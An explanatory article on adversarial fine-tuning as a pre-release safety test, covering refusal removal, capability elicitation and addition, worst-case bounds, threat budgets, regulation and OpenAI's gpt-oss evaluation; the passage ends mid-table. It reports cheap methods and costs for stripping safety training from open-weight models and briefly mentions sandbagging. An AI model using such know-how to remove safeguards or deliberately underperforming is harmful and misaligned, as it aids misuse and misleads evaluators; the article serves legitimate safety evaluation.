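# Adversarial fine-tuning before release: bounding what adapted versions of an AI model could do

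## Why evaluators fine-tune a model before release

In adversarial fine-tuning, an evaluator tests an AI model's safety by training it further to make it dangerous, as someone with that goal would. Evaluators do this before release because customers and strangers can alter a model once they have access to it, and the results of a safety test on the version the developer shipped (the base model) may not hold for the versions they make from it (its derivative models).

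In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the models and change them. Before the release, OpenAI tested the larger model on Gryphon Free Response, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. According to Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the version meant for release scored 0.0 because it refused to answer. A model with no information about biology would also have scored zero, so the result didn't show what the model could do if someone trained it to stop refusing. After OpenAI's researchers did that and added some training in biology, the model scored higher than the experts. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused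 unsafe prompts, and Wallace and colleagues object that such figures describe only the released version.

### What fine-tuning changes

A language model contains a very large set of numbers called weights, most of them arranged in matrices. Given some text, the model uses matrix multiplication to calculate a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Both its knowledge and its tendency to refuse certain requests depend on the weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further after the main training has ended, usually with far less data.

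In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies requests together with the answers the model ought to give. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is a user's request, sᵢ the standing instructions that accompany it, and aᵢ the answer the trainer wants. Each term is zero when the model is certain to give that answer and grows as the answer becomes less likely. The procedure works the same way whatever the answers contain, so an attacker can train a model to comply by using compliant answers as the aᵢ, just as a developer trains it to refuse by using polite refusals.

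Reinforcement learning needs no model answers. The model produces its own attempts, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded attempts more likely. Trainers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In the notation of Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, the trainer then maximises

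E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where R is the reward for answer y to request x, p₀ is the distribution of answers before training, q the distribution after it, and KL a standard measure of how far q has moved from p₀. A large β keeps the new model close to the old one.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight, which for a large model takes a lot of memory and leaves the trainer with a complete second copy to store. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weights and learn only a small correction to some of the matrices. If W is a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is

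W′ = W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and the trainer chooses it to be much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so at the beginning of training the adapted model behaves exactly like the original.

A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix, the size Hu and colleagues give for GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 together hold 98,304. The two thin matrices from all the adapted layers form an adapter, a small file that anyone with the base model can load, remove or swap for another. Hu and colleagues calculate that a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up about 354 gigabytes stored this way, against 35 terabytes as full copies. This convenience also helps people with bad intentions. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes an adapter of under 100 megabytes that removes the safeguards from any copy of Meta's Llama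 3 as soon as a user attaches it.

### Removing refusals, eliciting ability, adding ability

Further training can make a model more dangerous in three ways, and an evaluator who tests for only one can easily miss the others.

Refusal removal makes a model comply with requests it was trained to decline. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report that Meta's original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, while their adapted version refused 5. Evaluators also need to measure general ability, because careless training can leave a model that agrees to everything and writes nonsense. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) accordingly defines the attacker's goal as a model that complies with harmful requests and keeps its general ability. Lermen and colleagues measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects,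 and the score went from 0.62 to 0.63. A model that passes both tests is helpful-only, so an evaluator can ask it the dangerous-capability questions and treat the score as a measure of ability.

Capability elicitation gets the model to show an ability it has but does not display by default. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a class of memory errors called buffer overflows, and attributes the low figure to evaluators not drawing out what the model could do. Counting refusals would miss this problem, because the model isn't refusing the task. Evaluators have to put in more effort, through better prompts, more attempts, tools, or training on the task. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says they should enhance the model as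 much as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that how much effort is appropriate remains an open question, because some further improvement is always possible.

Elicitation also guards against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms on purpose. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks. It counts supervised fine-tuning as evidence that the model is not hiding ability, but adds that fine-tuning can fail to bring out an ability the model has.

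Capability addition teaches the model something it did not know. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the data on which it first trained gpt-oss, so someone who later trained the model on such material would be adding knowledge. Wallace and colleagues say that restoring the filtered documents might have raised their scores further. A test for addition has to include new material, so its result depends on what data the evaluator assumes an attacker can get. It also needs questions that were absent from the training data, because otherwise a high score may reflect memorised answers.

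It is hard to separate eliciting a capability from adding one, because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability and so, in a strict sense, can already write almost anything. Li and Liu therefore draw the line by what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts, search and training. Training counts as elicitation if it makes behaviour already within that reach more frequent, and as what they call capability creation if it brings new behaviour within reach. Both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can fall on either side of this line. Supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can teach something new, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting from the original model mostly changes how often the model does things it could already do.

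Their mathematics also helps explain why a little fine-tuning can remove refusals. At the optimum of the penalised objective above, the log odds between two answers equal their log odds before training plus the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose a compliant answer starts a thousand times less likely than a refusal. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so a reward advantage of 6.9β makes the two equally likely, and a larger advantage makes compliance more likely. The training does not have to teach the content of the answer, because the model could already produce it. For knowledge the model lacks, the starting probability is too close to zero for this kind of reweighting to help. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives another formal treatment of the same distinction, which suggests that the matter is not settled.

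### From attack to release test

The practice grew out of three papers published in October 2023. In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight safety-trained models from five organisations on 100 harmful examples each, within one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). The models then answered harmful questions, including some from categories left out of the fine-tuning, and stayed useful for ordinary requests. This undid safety training for which developers had used on the order of 100,000 examples.

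Qi and colleagues showed that keeping a model's weights private does not fully protect its safeguards. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service, where customers upload data and OpenAI does the training. Fine-tuning on ten examples, for under $0.20, made the model responsive to nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on popular, harmless datasets also weakened the safeguards, though less, so a company could release an unsafe version without meaning to.

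Lermen and colleagues extended the attack to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, then the most capable model with open weights, on one GPU for less than $200. Meta had described its safety training and adversarial testing of Llama 2 at length but had not discussed attackers who fine-tune the model. Lermen and colleagues urged developers to evaluate that risk before deciding whether to release weights, since nobody can recall them afterwards. *Badllama 3* reports that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, when doing so cost less than $2.50 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.

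Outsiders ran these demonstrations on models already in circulation, and mainly measured compliance. A release test had to measure how capable the altered model would be, while the developer could still hold the model back. OpenAI ran such a test for gpt-oss, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. The principle also has support in China. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Beijing-linked developer Z.AI and the safety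 organisation Concordia AI, calls such evaluations a necessary step.

### One test in place of thousands

Evaluators cannot rely on testing the derivatives themselves, because none exist at release and later there are too many. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the number of derivatives is limited only by the size of the community able to fine-tune, and that no mechanism ensures that anyone evaluates a derivative before people use it. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Testing even the public derivatives would be a large and endless job, and evaluators cannot access the private ones.

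A worst-case test avoids the need to count the versions people might make. If the most dangerous version anyone could make with given resources stays below the danger threshold, so does every other version made with those resources, whether its maker was malicious or careless. The developer gets the result before deciding whether to release the model.

A fine-tuning test covers only the danger it measures. Qi and colleagues imagine a school that fine-tunes a model into a tutor for teenagers and accidentally removes its safeguards. A reassuring score on biological weapons would not help the school, which would still have to test its own tutor. People can also build on adapted models that others have released. Tse and colleagues observe that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could never have done the work themselves. Evaluators therefore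 need to consider the skills and resources of the most capable party likely to share its work, plus whatever later users could add.

### The claim and its margin

The argument is easier to check in symbols. Let M be the base model and a an adaptation of it, such as an adapter or a full set of changed weights. Let s(M + a) be the score of the adapted model on a dangerous-capability test, and let A(b) be the set of all adaptations possible within an adversary budget b, which covers the attacker's compute, data, skill, time and form of access. The true maximum is

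S∗(b) = max s(M + a), taken over all a in A(b)

Nobody can observe this number. The evaluator tries a finite list of adaptations from A(b) and records the highest score among them, the tested maximum S′. Apart from random error in the scores, S′ cannot exceed S∗(b), because S∗(b) is the maximum over all of A(b). More attempts can raise S′, but the evaluator cannot tell from them whether S′ has reached S∗(b). Casper and colleagues note that even an ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, length and algorithm, and that exhaustive testing would require too much computation.

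What the evaluator has measured is therefore a lower bound, and what the developer needs is an upper one. The safety claim takes the form

S∗(b) ≤ S′ + m

where the margin m is an allowance for what the search missed. If T is the score at which the model would count as dangerous, the developer also needs S′ + m to be less than T. The whole weight of the argument rests on m, which no single training run supplies.

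Writers on evaluation disagree about how well test results can bound what a model could do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* holds that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, because no principled method shows that evaluators have drawn out the most a model can do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) accepts that results are lower bounds and recommends adding conservative safety margins. Tse and colleagues write that tampering tests give "tighter upper bounds" than ordinary testing. This is not literally true, because a finite search gives no upper bound without an added margin, but S′ after fine-tuning is usually closer to S∗(b) than the score of a model that refuses.

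Suppose the highest score found in testing is 48 and the danger threshold is 60. Whether the 12-point gap is reassuring depends partly on the trend in scores, whether different methods agree, and the length of the test. If the last two doublings of training compute raised the best score from 46 to 47 and then to 48, more training of the same kind looks unlikely to add another 12 points. If they raised it from 36 to 42 and then to 48, two more doublings at the same rate would reach 60, and the evaluator has to show that no attacker within the budget could carry them out. A second team that starts afresh and reaches 49 lends the margin some support, but if that team reaches 57, only 3 points remain. On a test of 100 right-or-wrong questions, chance alone puts an uncertainty of about ten points either side of a score of 48, before any allowance for a better attack.

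It also matters how likely the search was to find a higher-scoring adaptation if one existed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result, obtained within a limited budget, can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk. In the example, suppose the evaluator initially thinks it equally likely that an adaptation scoring 60 exists within the budget and that none does. If the search had a 90% chance of finding such an adaptation if it existed, failing to find one lowers the probability that it exists from one half to about 9%. If the chance was 50%, the same tested maximum of 48 lowers the probability only to one third, which few people would accept for a biological weapon.

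All of this holds only for a stated budget. Raising b enlarges the set A(b), so S∗(b) may rise while S′ stays the same. If real attackers have ten times the compute that the evaluator assumed, a derivative can exceed 60 even if the search was thorough and the margin was correct for the assumed budget.

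## Choosing the adversary and the pass mark

An evaluator should set the adversary budget b and the danger threshold T before any training starts. Someone who already knows that the best fine-tuned version scored 48 can make the model pass by setting the threshold at 55, or by deciding that no attacker would spend more than the evaluator did. Writing the claim down in advance removes much of that freedom. The claim specifies the model, who might alter it and with what resources, the tests, the score that would block the release, and a date after which nobody should rely on it.

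The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) advises developers to start even earlier, by writing "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile identifies a possible attacker, the harm they could cause, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the tasks the model would help with. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal group and a state would use automated searches for software flaws in different ways.

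The person who fine-tunes a model may not be the person who later misuses it. OpenAI's threshold for biology is whether a model would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues, however, assumed that a skilled group would fine-tune gpt-oss, and they note that a novice probably could not have assembled some of their training data. The two assumptions are consistent if experts alter the model and then share it with novices, and the evaluator should include that scenario in the threat profile.

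### Four modifiers and their budgets

The table compares four modifiers, meaning people or companies that change someone else's model. The skilled group's entries for compute, data and skill are based on Wallace and colleagues, and the other entries are illustrative.

| | Ordinary customer of a hosted service | Hobbyist with downloaded weights | Skilled group | Company retraining for legitimate ends |
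|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Up to about $1,000 in fees | One GPU, up to about $5,000 | $1 million to $10 million of GPU time | $10 million or more |
| Data | Its own files, which the host can inspect | Public datasets and text from other models | Public data, plus material it collects in the dangerous field | Private laboratory records and work by hired specialists |
| Skill | Can prepare a file of examples | Can run and adjust published code | Strong in machine learning, with the infrastructure for reinforcement learning | A full research team, including scientists in the field |
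| Time | Days | Weeks | Months | A year or more |
| Access | Uploads data and picks a few settings | All the weights | All the weights | All the weights, and it publishes the altered ones |

Removing refusals takes only a small part of even the customer's and the hobbyist's budgets. The rest of the money matters for adding ability.

The skilled group can make every adaptation the hobbyist can, so a bound that holds for the group also holds for the hobbyist. It holds for the hosted customer too, but it may be much stricter than a hosted model needs, because a customer who never holds the weights cannot use every method open to the group. Testing a hosted model only against ordinary customers would be too lenient, since a well-funded group can also open an account. A sensible adversary for a hosted model therefore has the group's money, skill and data but only the customer's access.

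Official documents offer little help with the numbers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. It requires them to protect unreleased weights from theft, and it describes one kind of thief as a team comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to €1 million. The Code gives no comparable figures for people who misuse a model. Evaluators have to match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" in each risk scenario, which developers write themselves.

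### The company that means no harm

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods used on gpt-oss. OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with more resources than the adversary in OpenAI's threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to use.

An evaluator has to limit how much money and talent the assumed adversary has. A natural limit is the point at which a company could train a comparable model from scratch, because the base model would then contribute little to whatever the company builds. Wallace and colleagues assume an adversary who cannot train such a model. But a company can have far more than a seven-figure budget and still be unable to do so, and the base model would help that company a great deal.

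The start-up is also easy to overlook because it means no harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous ability can be a by-product of training for general science or cybersecurity skills. The start-up may own experimental data that no attacker could buy, and it may keep the model's refusals in place in good faith. Once it publishes the weights, a hobbyist who could never have paid for the retraining only has to remove the refusals. If b₂ is the hobbyist's budget and b₄ the company's, the relevant score is close to S∗(b₂ + b₄), but the evaluator tested only against the skilled group's smaller budget. The bound may be correct for that group and still not apply to a model that anyone can download.

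An evaluator can deal with this by counting everything anyone has spent on the weights since release and stating the total above which the claim doesn't apply. The start-up may still exceed that total, but outsiders will then know that the claim no longer covers its model.

### Absolute and marginal pass marks

An absolute pass mark compares the model with a fixed level of danger, as in the condition S′ + m < T. It is hard to find a T that corresponds to real harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, describes the "High" level in biology as meaningful help to novices, which no benchmark measures directly. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared their fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that complied with all requests. OpenAI had judged o3, an earlier model, to be below High. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss is less capable than o3, it should be below High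 as well.

This inference depends on the judgment about o3, which was close. According to METR, o3 beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory protocols. The judgment that o3 was below the risk threshold therefore relied heavily on one benchmark, although o3 also scores below experts on a newer test, TroubleshootingBench.

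A marginal pass mark compares the model with what people can already obtain. Let R∗(b) be the highest score anyone could reach by adapting an existing model within the same budget, and let δ be the largest increase the developer will accept. The claim is then

S∗(b) − R∗(b) ≤ δ

The evaluator knows neither maximum, but can fine-tune the existing models too and record their best score, R′. Since R′ cannot exceed R∗(b), apart from random error, it is enough to show that S′ + m − R′ ≤ δ. The existing models need no margin of their own, because putting too little effort into them makes the new model look more dangerous by comparison, which errs on the side of caution. Wallace and colleagues knowingly made this kind of error when they compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning any of the three. They say that this underestimates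 the worst those models could do.

The argument for a marginal pass mark is that withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI gave the comparison with available models more weight for gpt-oss than in earlier releases because a developer can do little to intervene once weights are public. But the existing model may itself be too dangerous, so matching it does not show that a new model is safe. Small permitted increases can also add up over successive releases.

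The two pass marks can give opposite results. Suppose the tested maximum is 48 and the margin is 6, so the evaluator allows for a true maximum of 54. With a danger threshold of 60, the model passes the absolute test. If the best existing model reached 45 and the developer accepts an increase of 5, the model fails the marginal test, because the increase could be as large as 9. If instead the danger threshold is 50 and the best existing model reached 55, the model fails the absolute test and passes the marginal one. A developer who requires both passes would hold the model back in both examples, while one who accepts either pass would release it in both. Saying that an assessment "considers" absolute and marginal risk doesn't specify which rule the developer follows.

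Rule-makers also differ on what counts as already available. NIST asks developers to account for tools that attackers already have, including existing AI models. California's 2025 law on frontier models, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), is stricter. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). Under that definition, a developer cannot excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a rival's model gives the same one.

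The European Commission's Code lets a developer compare its model with a reference model, under conditions that address the main objection to marginal pass marks. The reference model must have gone on the market before the Code was published or have passed a full risk assessment, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also know the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards well, which a rival's downloadable weights may not reveal. If the new model scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and has no features likely to add risk, the developer has lighter duties and need not bring in outside evaluators. If the reference model stops qualifying, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment.

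### Fixing the threshold in advance

Pre-registration means recording the thresholds, and the rule for applying them, before anyone sees the results. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process that also considers threat models and available safeguards. When METR raised this again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

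The rule for classing a model as High matters as much as the model's scores. OpenAI's o3 beat experts on three of the four biology tests, so it would have been classed as High under a rule that required any three, but not under one that required all four. Both rules sound reasonable, so a developer who chooses between them after seeing the scores is choosing the model's classification. The choice would also have affected gpt-oss, since OpenAI used o3 as its yardstick.

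Judgment also has some value. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated what models could do, and that OpenAI corrected the test and reran it on all the models. A company bound to a fixed score on the faulty version would have relied on a meaningless threshold. METR grants that thresholds are hard to keep unchanged from one model to the next when developers add new benchmarks. As a compromise, it suggests that developers regularly update concrete thresholds and share them with the public or external reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. A developer could still depart from these thresholds, but would have to do so openly and give reasons. Private thresholds may discipline a company's own staff, but nobody outside can check whether the company kept to them.

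The Code requires something close to private pre-registration. Developers who sign it must write a safety framework that defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must finalise the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. Because the deadline depends on the release date, a developer could still choose the tiers after testing has begun.

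### What laws and standards say about altered models

None of the European, Californian and New York texts discussed here requires every developer to fine-tune its model adversarially before release, though the Code comes closest among those now in use. Its appendix on elicitation requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods, such as fine-tuning, and to at least match the relevant misuse actors. If the weights will be public, those actors can fine-tune, and it is hard to see how an evaluator could match them without doing the same. Where the case for release depends on safeguards, signatories must also test them under adversarial pressure, for example with fine-tuning attacks. These provisions amount to a requirement in practice for open-weight models, while developers of hosted models that customers cannot fine-tune have more choice of method.

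However, the European Commission describes the Code as voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is also voluntary, and is a second public draft that was open for comment until 15 March 2025. It recommends fine-tuning, among other methods, to get the highest performance out of a model during evaluation. It also recommends that, when interpreting the results, developers allow for attackers who could apply more effort or resources than the evaluator did. NIST's definition of the models covered includes those that people could easily modify to become dangerous, so refusing harmful requests does not exempt a model from the guidelines.

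California nearly adopted a binding duty in 2024 with SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill that September, according to CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost above $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care to evaluate whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and to describe in detail how its tests dealt with later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The bill did not specify how to test for such modifications.

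Its definition of a derivative, read literally, excludes all cheap fine-tunes, including attacks that cost a few hundred dollars. An earlier version, as Foley (2024) summarised it, included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The later text keeps a limit on computing but adds that the cost must exceed $10 million, a phrase the drafters may have carried over from the definition of a covered model. The separate duty to deal with later modifications would still have made developers consider cheap attacks.

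The law that followed, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It counts later fine-tuning towards the 10²⁶ operations that make a model a "frontier model", and requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a substantially modified version. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments in the report, and they decide in their own published frameworks what counts as a substantial modification. The provisions on frameworks and reports do not require fine-tuning tests, but they forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless made reasonably and in good faith. A company that publishes a claim about derivatives of its model therefore has a legal reason to word it carefully.

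New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that legislators adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and dropped a clause that would have covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act requires reports on substantially modified versions, but does not treat companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models as frontier developers. In California, too, the duties fall on those who have themselves used, or intend to use, enough computing to reach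 the threshold. Most hobbyists and start-ups that modify someone else's model will be well below it.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider under EU law, with a provider's legal duties, only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier neither knows that figure nor can estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The rule does not apply to the original provider, whose own later fine-tuning always counts as part of the same model, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. A modifier that crosses the threshold generally has duties only for its modification, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*,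 one that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties attached to such models.

If a dollar buys 10¹⁸ operations, a company could spend $30 million retraining a model that originally took 10²⁶ operations and still fall below the one-third threshold for becoming a provider. That is at least three times what an adversary with a seven-figure budget could spend. METR's biology start-up could therefore spend more than OpenAI's threat model assumes without reaching the EU's threshold, in which case it would have no duty as a provider to test what it published. The original developer is better placed to anticipate such a company, by allowing for its spending in the adversary budget before release.

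### A claim written out

A claim also needs an expiry date. Computing gets cheaper, researchers publish new data and training methods, and the models used for comparison change. The Code requires developers to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which their justification for release would no longer hold. Expiry cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded, but it tells the developer when to repeat the test and tells everyone else when to stop relying on the old result. In the following example, for an open-weight model, the names and figures are invented:

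> The developer registered this claim about Heron-1, version 1.0, on 2 November 2026, before starting adversarial fine-tuning. It plans to release the model with open weights on 1 February 2027. The claim is that, until 1 November 2027, nobody working within a set budget will be able to turn Heron-1 into a model that scores 60 or more out of 100 on either of two unpublished tests, one on planning work with dangerous pathogens and one on finding errors in laboratory protocols. The budget is $5 million of computing at November 2026 cloud prices, all public data and 20,000 examples written by hired biologists, ten engineers experienced in reinforcement learning, nine months of work, and full access to the weights. Everything anyone spends on altering the weights after release counts towards this budget, including spending by companies with legitimate aims that publish their results. The developer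 will release Heron-1 only if, on each test, the highest score among its fine-tuned versions plus a margin of 8 points is both below 60 and no more than 10 points above the best score the developer can reach by fine-tuning Kestrel-2, the most capable open-weight model now available, with the same methods and budget. If the developer changes a test or threshold, it will publish the change and its reasons before running the test again. The claim expires early if anyone publishes a derivative of Heron-1 that took more than $5 million of computing to make, or if the price of computing falls by half.

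## The two training runs, worked through on gpt-oss

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss is the fullest published example of adversarial fine-tuning before a release. The study came out on 5 August 2025, and a revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The researchers trained the model to stop refusing, and then to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

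Wallace and colleagues worked on the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which has about 117 billion weights, because it is more capable. They used a nearly finished version, whereas OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives results for the released version, so the two sets of scores are not exactly comparable. Wallace and colleagues say the two versions have similar capabilities, but an evaluator with enough time should still repeat the test on the final weights, since the safety claim is about those.

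OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that speeds up AI research. The researchers did not fine-tune gpt-oss for this, because the model was not close to the High level and its original training had already covered many software and research tasks. They tested only the released model and a version without refusals for this danger.

### Removing the refusals

The researchers used reinforcement learning to remove the refusals, rewarding the model when it complied with unsafe requests. After they lightly adjusted the training settings, the model refused almost no unsafe requests and maintained its score on GPQA, a set of very hard graduate-level science questions.

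Earlier attacks mostly used supervised fine-tuning, which also works. But gpt-oss reasons in writing before it answers, and training it to imitate text from another source may disturb that reasoning. Wallace and colleagues report that their method changes refusal behaviour while largely preserving the model's reasoning. People can also remove refusals by editing the weights without further training.

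This step doesn't require OpenAI's resources. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) fine-tuned five models of 3 to 8 billion weights with 20 passes through a set of 300 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The attack success rate, which is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, rose from between 0.3% and 8.7% to above 96% in every model.

The training examples and test prompts came from the same dataset, HEx-PHI, so the models could have scored highly partly by memorising answers. Goel and colleagues therefore tested them on four other sets of harmful prompts. On a scale where higher scores mean more harmful output, the fine-tuned models averaged 0.83 on HEx-PHI, 0.85 on HarmBench, 0.75 on SORRY-Bench, 0.41 on BeaverTails and 0.31 on PROBE-Bench. The training clearly affected responses to requests the models had not seen, though unevenly, and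 the low scores may partly reflect the tests themselves. An evaluator should measure refusals on prompts that differ from the training examples, and should measure them separately in the dangerous field being assessed, because any refusals that remain there will lower the capability score.

Goel and colleagues ran the attack to test a defence that penalises drift from the original model more heavily when a training example looks harmful. The defence kept the attack success rate to about 9% or less. But it works only if whoever trains the model turns it on, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who has the weights.

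### Checking that the model still works

If removing refusals damages the model's knowledge or reasoning, the evaluator will report a tested maximum that a more careful attacker could exceed. If it had lowered the model's score by 6 points in the earlier example, half of the 12-point gap below the danger threshold would have come from the evaluator's mistake.

Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, removed refusals from ten open-weight models, including the smaller gpt-oss. That model had refused 99 of 100 harmful requests and afterwards refused 2. None of the ten altered models refused more than 3, so on refusals alone they all look equally good. Their general ability differed more:

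| Model | GPQA before | GPQA after | Maths before | Maths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9% | 62.6% | 87.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.3% | 59.1% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.6% | 51.5% | 75.0% | 63.3% |

An evaluator who measured dangerous capability with the altered Qwen3-8B would be testing a noticeably weaker model than an attacker could make, although Zhao and Dong call the losses minor and the maths test has only 64 problems. The Qwen3-14B results suggest that much of the loss is avoidable. An evaluator who finds a loss like this should change the training settings and repeat the run before measuring dangerous capability.

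The control test should also be close to the skill that matters. After refusal removal in OpenAI's run, the model's GPQA score stayed about the same, but its score on ProtocolQA, which tests finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, fell from 26.5% to 22.5%. That is a drop of about four questions out of 108 and may well be chance, but it would be worth checking because ProtocolQA was the test that mattered most to OpenAI's judgment about biology. GPQA also became less useful as a control once the researchers included its biology questions in the training data for the biology run.

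### The biology run

For biology, Wallace and colleagues started again from the nearly finished model and mixed the refusal-removal data with new tasks. They trained the model to search the web while it reasoned, because OpenAI had earlier found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. They also collected training data close to the skills they wanted to measure. This included public question sets on biology, chemistry, DNA cloning and laboratory protocols, and private sets on chemistry and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists seldom write down). They added the browsing tasks that OpenAI had used to train Deep Research, its web research tool.

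In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. The researchers took protocols from the internet, used o3 to insert mistakes, and trained gpt-oss to find them. METR (2025) had recommended training data more like ProtocolQA. Inserting the mistakes also gives the trainer a known answer for each protocol, so scoring does not require an expert.

The researchers used four main tests: Gryphon Free Response, ProtocolQA, TroubleshootingBench and a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench both ask for the mistake in a laboratory procedure, but ProtocolQA uses published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench uses ones that scientists had carried out and that are not available online. Only Gryphon drew many refusals, because the other tests ask harmless questions about skills an attacker would need. To stop the model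 from looking up answers, OpenAI blocked certain websites, ran a classifier over the browsing records and checked every flagged case by hand.

These are the scores that Wallace and colleagues plotted, in percent:

| Model | Tacit knowledge | Gryphon Free Response | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss with its refusals | 68.0 | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss, refusals removed | 67.0 | 62.5 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
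| The same, with browsing | 75.4 | 66.9 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
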